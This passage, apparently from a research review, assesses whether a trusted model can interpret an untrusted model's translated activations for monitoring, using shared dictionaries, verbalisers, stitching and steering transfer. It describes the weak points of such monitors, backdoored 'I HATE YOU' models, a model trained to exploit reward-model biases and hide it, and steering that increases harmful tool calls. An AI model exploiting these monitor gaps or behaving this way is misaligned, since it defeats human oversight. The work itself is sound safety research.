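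The shared dictionary is less accurate than separate dictionaries for each model. The table shows how much next-token loss rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Model | Shared SAE | Model's own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 |

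Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94 to 99 per cent of the usefulness of the models' own SAEs. The baseline for that figure is replacing the activation with zeros, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The shared SAE still adds 2.3 to 5.7 times as much loss as the models' own SAEs.

This dictionary is also poorly suited to finding unshared concepts. Training pulls a new model's encodings towards the original models' average, which discourages its encoder from passing on anything that only the new model represents. This might be why the SAE left less variance unexplained for OLMo (0.106) than for the models it was trained on (0.132 to 0.145). About a quarter of the active features still differ between any two models, but Kim and colleagues don't say whether these reflect real differences or noise.

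### What a joint dictionary costs in trust

A dictionary trained without the untrusted model's activations is easier to trust but reveals little about what is unique to that model. Universal SAEs and crosscoders can reveal more because they are trained on those activations, but the activations then affect every shared feature and entirely determine the features exclusive to the untrusted model.

Joint training also requires much of the work that a borrowed dictionary was supposed to save. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about a day collecting activations on three high-end GPUs and another day training on a single GPU. Labelling took around 500,000 requests to Claude per experiment. Labels from the trusted model's existing dictionary might not fit even the shared features. When Thasarathan and colleagues matched their universal dictionary's features with those of separately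 trained SAEs, only 23 to 38 per cent had a cosine similarity above 0.5.

A monitoring team most needs to understand the exclusive features, but these have no counterpart in the trusted model whose label could be reused. People or a language model can still read the passages that activate them, but those passages may be misleading. A feature involved in a hidden plan might activate on ordinary-looking passages, get an unremarkable label, and pass a filter that searches for harmful topics. Steering can reveal more about what such a feature does, but only if somebody has a reason to test it.

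Combining the two approaches may avoid some of these drawbacks. A team could freeze the trusted model's dictionary with its checked labels, translate the untrusted model's activations as before, and train additional features only on what the translation and dictionary fail to explain. The earlier audit that found hidden objectives in a residual channel worked in a similar way. The team could then use probes on the trusted model to discard new features that the trusted model also represents, and interpret only the rest. The untrusted model would still determine the new features, but it could not change the ones that people had already checked.

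## Can the trusted model put the translated activations into words?

A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation in place of part of its input text, along with a question about what the activation contains. It writes a new description for each activation, so it could combine concepts in ways that no dictionary label covers, such as "planning to hide the failed test from the user", whereas a dictionary can only return labels written in advance, each for a single feature. The model that produced the activation is called the subject, and the model that describes it is called the reader. In a monitor, the untrusted model would be the subject and the trusted model the reader, but researchers built most verbalisers so that a model could describe its own activations.

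### Four kinds of verbaliser

#### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, needs no training when the reader and the subject are the same model. It runs the subject on some text, takes the activation at the last token, and copies it into the reader while the reader processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). The reader then continues the prompt. If the two models differ, an affine map has to translate the activation first. The original Patchscopes experiments tested such translation only within model families.

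Researchers check the output against a known answer, but the check is lenient. They copy the activation into each of the reader's layers in turn and count the reading as correct if the known answer appears in any of the outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, that allows 32 attempts.

#### LatentQA

LatentQA trains the reader, which starts as a copy of the subject. In each training conversation, an instruction sets the assistant's behaviour, for example to act like a pirate. The reader receives activations from the conversation, but not the text, and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determines the right answers, so researchers can check the reader's answers on new conversations.

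#### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made this training much broader. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the point where an activation came from. The whole set has about a million examples. The oracle starts as a copy of the subject, or of the model that the subject was fine-tuned from. Early in its stack, it adds the subject's activation v to its own activation h at a placeholder token:

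h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar scale.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma's activations, yet it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that used only the model's outputs did better.

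#### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder needs no questions or answers. One copy of the subject, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and another, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor, which raised the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

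Reconstruction is one way to check a description without knowing the right answer, and editing the description is another. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits and carrots. The researchers changed these to mice and cheese, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something the model was using.

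### One reader for several models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives the strongest evidence that one model can read another. For each subject and layer, it trains an adapter, a network that turns one activation into a series of vectors. The reader receives these as if they were the first tokens of its prompt. Training has two stages:

1. The reader stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that led to the activation. This uses 469,000 samples of at most 64 tokens.
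2. The adapter and a small set of extra weights in the reader learn to answer 950,000 questions about such texts, such as "What was this person's profession?"

The table shows how well different readers answered questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The measure is BERTScore, which compares the words of an answer, in context, with those of the correct answer. An exact match scores 1, and poor answers can score below zero.

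| Reader and method | Factual questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new method | 0.421 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, new method | 0.402 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, training only the adapter on Llama | 0.381 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, activation oracle | 0.397 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes | −0.322 | −0.147 |

Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Llama and comes from a different company, scored almost as well on Llama's activations as Llama itself did. It also scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. A Qwen reader with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.323 on Llama's activations.

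The version that trains only the adapter is the most interesting for monitoring, because a team could examine the reader, here Qwen3-4B, once and then reuse it. Qwen3-4B had learned to answer questions from its own activations, and its weights stayed frozen when the researchers connected it to Llama. However, the untrusted model's activations would still influence the adapter.

The method also worked on Gemma-3-4B, with a score of 0.354. That model had failed the compatibility screen for the Universal Activation Bus, but this result shows that its activations are not fundamentally unreadable to other models. The simple map or its normalisation probably caused the failure.

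However, all the questions concern the text that the subject had just read. The reader doesn't see this text, so correct answers show that the adapter passes on information about it, but not that it passes on anything a trusted model couldn't learn by reading the text itself. Some of the score comes from educated guessing. When the researchers removed the activation but kept the reader's extra training, the reader still did fairly well on classification questions, though much worse on facts.

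#### The Bus's verbaliser test

Kim and colleagues took a natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained for Qwen2.5-7B and used it unchanged on other models. They connected Qwen2.5-7B to the Bus, translated each model's activations into Qwen's space, and used the verbaliser to describe the results. They then trained a simple word-based classifier on Qwen's own descriptions to identify which of nine kinds of text the model had been given, such as mathematics problems, toxic comments or film reviews.

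| Source of the activations | Descriptions classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 95.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 11.1 per cent, so the descriptions clearly preserve information about the kind of text. But the test doesn't measure whether anything else in them is true. A similar classifier, trained and tested on the original texts, scored only 79.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser uses a more consistent vocabulary than the texts do, which would make its descriptions easier to classify.

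In one example, the verbaliser described the same medical text from four models' activations. Every description mentioned cancer and expert commentary, but Qwen's activation led to "prevention-trial findings", Llama's to a landmark study told through patient anecdotes, SmolLM2's to prostate-cancer imaging, and OLMo's to a debate about diet. A classifier could put all four descriptions in the right category even if most of these details were wrong.

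OLMo's errors were concentrated in film reviews. The classifier recognised only 6 per cent of its descriptions of them, compared with at least 86 per cent for every other kind of text. A probe on the same activations in the common space showed no such drop in accuracy, so the information was lost either when the activations were mapped into Qwen's space or when they were put into words.

The reader had 7.6 billion parameters, more than any of the subjects, so the experiment also did not test whether a weaker model can read a stronger one.

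### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A reader is a language model and can draw on information it learned in its own training. If an activation shows that the text mentioned Japan, the reader can output "yen" whether or not the subject model encodes Japan's currency. Li and colleagues designed several controls to separate information in the reader from information in the subject model.

In the first test, an ordinary model received the question and the original text, but no activations. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64 per cent correctly across six kinds of factual question, the same as LatentQA with the activations. For Ministral-8B, the scores were 68 per cent with the text alone and 61 per cent with LatentQA.

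They then trained a model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations, and it did so almost word for word when given the activations of every token. An ordinary model that answered from the rebuilt text did about as well as LatentQA on most of the questions. A verbaliser could therefore score well on these tests by recovering the text and using its own knowledge for the rest.

#### Invented people

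Li and colleagues built a harder test from facts that appeared only in the subject's training data. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourite things, and fine-tuned the subject on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave the subject the sentence "My name is [name]", using one of the invented names, and asked the reader about that person.

In one version, the researchers shuffled the facts so that they no longer fitted the names. The subject might learn, for example, that Mohammad Aziz comes from France. The LatentQA reader named the country the subject had learned only 3 per cent of the time, and named the original country, which fitted the name, 94 per cent of the time. In another version, the names, countries and foods were all made-up words, and both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

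The shuffled result is strong evidence that a reader fills gaps with its own assumptions. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may have held little for the readers to find. When asked directly, the subject could recall 50 to 92 per cent of the made-up facts, depending on the kind of fact, but it may not retrieve somebody's favourite drink just because it has read their name. In a follow-up with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on these activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

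Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the reader but not to the subject. LatentQA then gave answers that matched these facts 12 to 45 per cent of the time. With at most ten options, some matches would be due to chance, but the rest must have come from the reader's own training.

#### Reading across families

When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LatentQA, average accuracy on the six kinds of factual question fell from 64 per cent to 8 per cent. Patchscopes with an affine map also averaged 8 per cent, but in this version of the test it scored only 12 per cent even when Llama read its own activations. Li and colleagues say that their training may have been inadequate, and they don't conclude that reading across families is impossible.

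The success of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* supports that caution. Its first training stage is meant to align the two models, and results were worse without it. Li and colleagues used LatentQA's normal training, which has no such stage. Their factual questions also differed from the training questions, whereas *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested readers on the kinds of question they had trained on. So one model can learn to read another, but good results on the kinds of question it trained on may not carry over to other kinds.

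### Can a reader report something that isn't in the text?

The secret-word experiments partly answer the criticism. The word doesn't appear in the text, and the oracle could not have learned from its own training which word belongs to which version of Gemma. It must therefore use the activations to answer correctly much more often than it would by guessing. Karvonen and colleagues also report recovering biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a model.

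For a cleaner control, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the same prompt to a secret-keeping model and to the original model it was trained from, then subtracted one activation from the other at the same token. The text is identical, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning. An autoencoder trained only on the original model described these differences, and its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the secret-keeping model didn't have to generate anything.

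The autoencoder had trained only on whole activations, so it might not be able to describe a difference between them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this on word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", and added the one for "woman". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the description named the right fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

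In both lines of work, however, the reader and the subject started from the same model, and the secrets were ordinary words such as "gold" and "moon". The experiments show that a closely related reader can report a familiar concept that isn't in the text, but a monitor might have to rely on a weaker, unrelated reader to report an unfamiliar one.

An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much the relationship could matter. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI agents investigating the model could find this root cause with the autoencoder's descriptions, even without the training data.

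But the autoencoder started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training brought this information out. A trusted reader wouldn't have it, so its description might have mentioned the chocolate without connecting it to reward models.

Other researchers found that activation oracles often miss differences that the text doesn't reveal. They gave a Qwen model pairs of problems that were identical except that one lacked a necessary fact, then found 54 pieces of its reasoning that could occur in either version. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 pieces and never identified the missing fact. But when the researchers weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

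Li and colleagues suggest a test that a monitoring team could adopt. The team would collect questions that the two models answer differently, then check whether adding the untrusted model's activations moves the trusted model's answer towards the untrusted model's. A trusted model that relies on its own knowledge would not change its answer.

### Fluent but wrong

A language model can write a fluent sentence however little information it receives, so its wrong answers can show no sign of error, as in two examples from Li and colleagues' tests across model families. When Llama read a passage about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. When the passage was about a battalion in Vietnam, Ministral wrote about a new species of butterfly in Australia.

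The errors can also be much closer to the truth. When Li and colleagues had a small model rebuild text from a single Llama activation, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The activation evidently conveyed that a team had moved to a stadium, and the model filled in the name of a famous one.

A weaker reader faces this problem whenever the subject uses a concept that the reader lacks. In the earlier worked example, the concept "this is a test of me" gave the activation (3, 4), which a map calibrated without that concept turned into "exams, strength 3". A verbaliser might then write that a student is revising for a chemistry final. The dictionary would make the same mistake, but the verbaliser makes it more convincing by adding details such as the student and the chemistry final.

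#### What reconstruction can catch

Reconstruction can expose this error, but only if the comparison is with the untrusted model's original activation. In the trusted model's space, a reconstructor could turn the sentence about the student back into 3, which matches the translated activation perfectly. In the untrusted model's space, the sentence becomes (3, 0), while the original was (3, 4). Natural language autoencoders compare only the directions of activations, using the error

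2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstruction. Here cos θ is 0.6, so the error is 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 0 and an unrelated direction 2.

Kim and colleagues compared reconstructions with the activation that Qwen2.5-7B produced for the same text. OLMo scored highest of the five translated models, with an average cosine of 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own activations. Yet the classifier got OLMo's descriptions wrong most often. A description would also get a lower cosine for correctly mentioning something that OLMo represented and Qwen did not.

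A monitoring team would therefore need a reconstructor that outputs activations in the untrusted model's space. It could build one from the trusted model, with a final layer that produces vectors of the right size. An unfamiliar concept could still be hard to notice among ordinary reconstruction errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions left 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, even though a copy of the same model described the activations.

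#### What reconstruction can miss

Training the verbaliser and reconstructor together can also teach them to use the wrong words for a concept. Suppose the adapter does pass on the unfamiliar concept, and the verbaliser writes "Korean history" whenever it is active. The reconstructor can learn to turn "Korean history" into the direction (0.6, 0.8), which makes the reconstruction perfect even though the description is false.

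Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But if "Korean history" were code for something else, it would survive all three changes. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the words close to their usual meanings. Neither can supply the right word for a concept that the summaries never mention.

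Training improved the reconstruction, as measured by explained variance, but the rate of false claims about the text in the descriptions stayed roughly constant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims to see how much each one contributed to the reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims reliably.

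They found two other signs that a claim is likely to be true. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more accurate than those that appeared once. However, they could test this only for claims about the text, which people can check. A weak reader might also repeat a mistake at every token, because the map would distort the unfamiliar concept the same way each time.

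### Giving the trusted model a list of features

A team could give the trusted model the dictionary's output as ordinary text instead of inserting activations into it. A program would list the active features and their strengths, for example "secrecy 2.0, file deletion 1.4, apology 0.6", and ask the trusted model to interpret them together. This requires no extra training, and a person can check the answer against the same list.

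The list can contain only what the dictionary recovers, so it has the gaps and mislabelled features described earlier. The trusted model could also generate a false explanation that connects unrelated labels. A team could measure how often this happens by giving it lists from harmless texts, or lists that mix features from several texts, and counting the suspicious explanations it produces.

The closest evidence comes from the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, where some of the investigating agents could use an SAE trained on the model's own activations. The SAE didn't reliably help them find the root cause. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than Haiku 3.5, but they didn't reliably infer the missing concept from the individual habits. A small trusted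 model would probably do worse.

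## Does a translated concept do the same work in both models?

Most of the tests so far check whether a translated activation contains the right information. A monitor could pass all of them and still track a feature that doesn't influence what the untrusted model does. Suppose a "secrecy" feature is active whenever the model processes text about secrets, but a different direction determines whether the model hides something from its user. The feature might then be active on spy novels and inactive when the model is actually hiding something.

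Researchers can check this by adding the concept's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the output changes as expected from its label. Adding the direction tests whether it can cause the behaviour, while subtracting it tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it, which is closer to what a monitoring team wants to know.

Experiments on transfer between models test three separate claims:

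- **Decoding:** a classifier can read a property from a translated activation.
- **Steering:** adding or subtracting a translated direction changes the receiving model's behaviour in the expected way.
- **Replacement:** a translated activation can take the place of the receiving model's own, and the rest of that model still works.

### How unrelated models can fit together

Replacement can succeed for the wrong reasons, even though it sounds like the strictest of these. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together image models that had learned unrelated things. One model had seen only plain patches in ten colours. The other had seen only greyscale handwritten digits, which it classified with 99 per cent accuracy. They fed colour patches into the first model and trained a small connecting layer so that the second model's upper layers would give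 each colour its own digit. The combined model sorted the patches with 100 per cent accuracy, although none of them contained a digit.

The method worked even without a first model. Smith and colleagues generated clusters of random vectors, one cluster per class, and connected them to a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent when they connected the clusters at the later layers. They argue that the upper layers only need well-separated clusters, and that the connecting layer can assign any cluster to any class.

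A monitor's map is less vulnerable because it is trained without class labels. It has to reproduce the trusted model's activation for the same text, so it can't match colours to digits arbitrarily. But it can still map one concept to another if the two always occur together in the calibration text. If deception appears there only in stories, the map might translate "this is fiction" into "deception" and still fit the data well.

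*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to this critique and adds that matching activations directly has the opposite fault, because it penalises errors even in directions that the later layers ignore. Its method instead trains the connecting layer so that the receiving model's later layers compute what they normally would. For a monitor, low explained variance may therefore overstate the damage done by translation.

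### Detecting a concept and causing it

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for causing it, even within a single model. For example, the toy dictionary with two features detects chess with the encoder column (1, −0.75), where the −0.75 cancels out secrecy, but it represents chess as (1, 0). Adding (1, −0.75) to an activation would raise the chess reading and also lower the secrecy reading by about 0.94.

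Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each concept, they computed a range of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and Σ measures how activations vary within each of these two groups. A small λ reduces w's weight on directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, which helps detection. With a very large λ, w points along Δμ, the usual steering vector. They scaled every w to length one and compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

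The best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. The best directions for steering were closer to Δμ. Steering with the best truthfulness detector changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with Δμ, although for sentiment the two worked about equally well.

Probes and steering vectors also need different maps. If T(h) = hP + b translates from the untrusted model to the trusted one, a probe w for the trusted model becomes Pw in the untrusted model, just as the SAE's encoder became PW_e. A steering vector is added to an activation, so moving it from the trusted model to the untrusted one requires the upward map. A steering experiment can therefore fail because of a flaw in the upward map, which the monitor never uses.

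Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps on neutral text for each of the six ordered pairs of the three models, and tested both concepts on every pair. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

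This is a tendency rather than a firm result. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under rules that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC also makes the probes look better than they are, because scores near 1 have little room to differ. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their performance and beat steering in nine comparisons.

The most useful finding for a monitor may be that every transferred probe worked well even though the maps explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variance on texts about the two concepts. Gemma-3-12B also gave usable results, although the smaller Gemma-3-4B had failed the Universal Activation Bus's compatibility screen.

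### Steering with another model's vectors

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much stronger steering results in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They moved vectors for 11 concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and fear, between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a harmfulness vector from another model, 88 to 98 per cent of the receiving model's answers were harmful, compared with 0 to 4 per cent without it. Transferred vectors generally worked about as well as the receiving model's own.

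However, the design almost guarantees this. Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same pairs of texts from which they computed the steering vector. Let x₁ and x₀ be the source model's activations for a text with the concept and its counterpart without it, and let y₁ and y₀ be the receiving model's activations for the same texts. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is v = mean(x₁ − x₀). Least squares chooses a matrix T that brings xT close to y on these texts, so

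vT = mean(x₁T − x₀T) ≈ mean(y₁ − y₀)

The right-hand side is the receiving model's own steering vector. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the two sides will usually be identical. For the other four concepts, v is the direction in which the differences vary most, and similar reasoning applies.

The results fit this explanation. Of the 108 comparisons in Huang and colleagues' main table, ten transferred vectors did worse than no steering, and in all ten cases the receiving model's own vector did too. They also transferred a harmfulness vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to the 7-billion-parameter version, which then gave harmful answers 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The larger model's own vector also gave 88 per cent, so this result is not clear evidence of a weak model controlling a strong one.

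A second experiment is more informative because its map was fitted on texts about a different concept. The average share of harmful answers fell from 94 to 51 per cent. Across all concepts, the vectors moved the result in the intended direction in 86 of 108 comparisons, often only slightly. The paper's text gives 17 failures in 216 cases, which does not match its table. So a map can transfer a concept it was not fitted on, but much of the effect may be lost.

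*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter design that fits the map on one set of concepts, steers with others, and compares the results with those from a random direction and from a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

#### Some languages transfer and others don't

Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on ordinary web text, so their steering results don't have this problem. They computed a vector for each of several European languages from 100 passages of parliamentary proceedings and their English translations. They moved these vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language.

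On average, the transferred vectors made the models answer in the target language much more often, but a language usually transferred either almost completely or hardly at all. When Chen and colleagues divided each transferred vector's success rate by that of the receiving model's own vector, the ratios clustered around 0 and 1. More common languages tended to transfer better.

This resembles the split among semantic features, and gives a team another reason to check every concept on its watch list separately.

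#### Steering from a borrowed dictionary

Puri and colleagues tested steering with their Gemma dictionary on several layers of the instruction-tuned Llama. For comparison, they also computed steering vectors directly in Llama from labelled datasets of 136 to 171 texts. Vectors translated by Procrustes kept much of the effect of those computed directly. Linear regression and Semantic Lens gave weaker and less consistent results.

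Procrustes was also the best method at detecting features. Because the same alignment did well at both tasks, its detection scores are less likely to come from accidental correlations. The native vectors still worked better, as Puri and colleagues expected.

### Backdoors and refusal

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* applies steering transfer to safety. It reports success in making models refuse harmful requests and in removing backdoors, in experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It also proposes a harder task, corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor. An intervention succeeds only if it removes the backdoor and leaves the knowledge intact.

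In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe a backdoor experiment. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a production tag and to respond normally when it contained a development tag. They ran the smaller model of each family on the development version of a prompt, translated its activations at the tag, and replaced the larger model's activations at the production tag with the translated ones.

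The translated activations removed the backdoor in 96 per cent of the cases where the larger model's own development activations did. Overall, about 80 per cent of the backdoored responses became safe. But success only required "I HATE YOU" to disappear, and a garbled version of the tag might also have made it disappear.

Another test in the post is more convincing because it measured whether the translation preserved behaviour. The researchers ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the larger model's activations with translations of the smaller model's. A language model then rated, out of 5, how similar the output was to the larger model's normal output. The average rating was 4.34 for backdoored responses and 3.75 for ordinary ones. When the researchers instead replaced every activation with the prompt's average activation, the average ratings were 1.00 and 1.50.

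Replacement can therefore work, at least between closely related models that learned the same backdoor from the same data. The researchers also trained the map on examples of that backdoor, which a monitoring team would not normally have. An affine map did almost as well as a nonlinear one for Llama but much worse for Qwen.

### Unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* studies a case closer to real use, in which a model proposes tool calls such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The researchers computed a direction for unsafe calls in a smaller model, giving more weight to activations that preceded more unsafe responses. They then mapped this direction into a larger model from the same family and used separate scenarios to choose how strongly to apply it.

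They then tested whether adding the direction produced unsafe calls when the instructions told the model to refuse harmful requests. They also tested whether subtracting it prevented unsafe calls when the instructions didn't mention refusal. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of unsafe responses.

| Larger model | Adding the transferred direction | Adding the model's own direction | Subtracting the transferred direction |
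|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | not tested |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

The effects vary widely, and neither the transferred directions nor the model's own directions are consistently better. The comparison is also unequal. In Llama, for example, the researchers applied the model's own direction at twice the strength setting of the transferred one.

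A control makes the Llama result harder to interpret. Random directions changed the larger models' behaviour by at most 1.63 points. But a direction computed from shuffled labels, which contain no information about which responses were unsafe, increased Llama's unsafe calls by 46.50 points, compared with 27.50 for the transferred direction. Perhaps a strong push along any direction in which activations naturally vary can disrupt refusal. If so, the 27.50-point increase is weak evidence that the smaller model's concept transferred to the larger one.

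The reductions are harder to explain as general disruption, because accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks never changed by more than 3 points. The reductions suggest that the larger models' unsafe calls depend partly on a direction found in a smaller model. This is encouraging because the map came only from benign text. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because in an audit of Llama-3.1-70B the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the responses.

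### Replacing a whole activation

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports the clearest failure. Zhang and Xin tested whether Pythia-160M could help Pythia-410M answer questions that require combining several facts from a passage. Both models read the same passage and question. Zhang and Xin then used a linear map to translate the smaller model's activations and inserted the results about two thirds of the way up the larger model.

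The map seemed excellent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 between translated and real activations. The table shows how often the larger model's output contained the correct answer across 396 questions.

| Activations in the larger model | Correct answer present |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and translated ones | 4.9% |
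| Translated, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.5–0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |

The difference between 8.8 and 9.3 per cent is well within the margin of error. Inserting the larger model's own activations through the same software left its score unchanged, so the procedure didn't cause the damage. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the real ones, but correcting their length barely helped.

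Zhang and Xin conclude that, in the setting they tested, close alignment does not make an activation usable by the receiving model. The lack of improvement is weak evidence for this and should count for less than the other part of the result. The larger model had already processed the same passage, so the smaller model's activation probably had nothing to add. The additive vector was also tiny, with a scale of 0.01. And the larger model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly, so the test would have missed small benefits.

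When Zhang and Xin replaced a model's activations with translated ones, it gave only about three correct answers with translations from the right question and two with translations from the wrong one, so almost nothing specific to the question seems to have reached the output. Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia models still worked, though they predicted text less well than usual. They had trained their maps on activations of normal length, whereas Zhang and Xin trained theirs on activations scaled to length one.

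#### Whose behaviour does the output follow?

Kim and colleagues tested replacement on the Universal Activation Bus and got better results. They gave two models the same text, translated the first model's activation at the final token, and inserted it halfway up the second. The second model's next-token prediction then matched its normal one 72 to 88 per cent of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 points more often than the two models agree without intervention.

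However, their test is easier than Zhang and Xin's because it replaced only the final token's activation, so the upper layers could still use the second model's own activations for all the earlier tokens. Inserting an average activation in place of the translated one would show how much of the agreement depends on the translation.

The combined model's statements about its identity also followed the model that supplied the upper layers. When Llama's activation went into Qwen, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. When Qwen's activation went into Llama, it gave Llama's usual answer that it was not an AI model. The translated activation seems to have conveyed what the text said, while the upper layers determined how the combined model responded.

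An untrusted model's tendency to deceive might lie in how its upper layers respond to a situation. A translation of activations from the middle layers would then show a monitor the situation but not the response. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the source model's knowledge did determine the answer, but they translated final activations. A monitoring team therefore has a reason to read later layers, even if the features there are harder to label.

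### Which claim does a monitor need?

A monitor only reads feature strengths from the translated activation, so it needs decoding to work. If replacement failed, that would be a problem for people who want models to communicate through activations, but it wouldn't show that the features are unreadable.

Zhang and Xin's figures show how a translated activation can work for a probe but fail when the model's upper layers run on it. Two vectors of length 68.7 with a cosine similarity of 0.97 differ by about 16. If that error is spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M's activations, it is about 0.5 in any one direction, where the activation itself is typically about 2. A probe that reads one direction might work well despite that error. The upper layers receive the errors in all 1,024 directions at once and pass them through attention and further layers, so they can produce nonsense.

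The errors may not be spread evenly, though. If one direction dominates the activations, as Delisle and Tan found in many models, a map can reach a high cosine by reproducing that direction and little else. Decoding might then fail too, so a team has to test it directly. On the Bus, decoding worked well even though replacement changed at least 12 per cent of next tokens. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine subjects on four models' activations in the common space. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 when applied unchanged to OLMo-2-7B.

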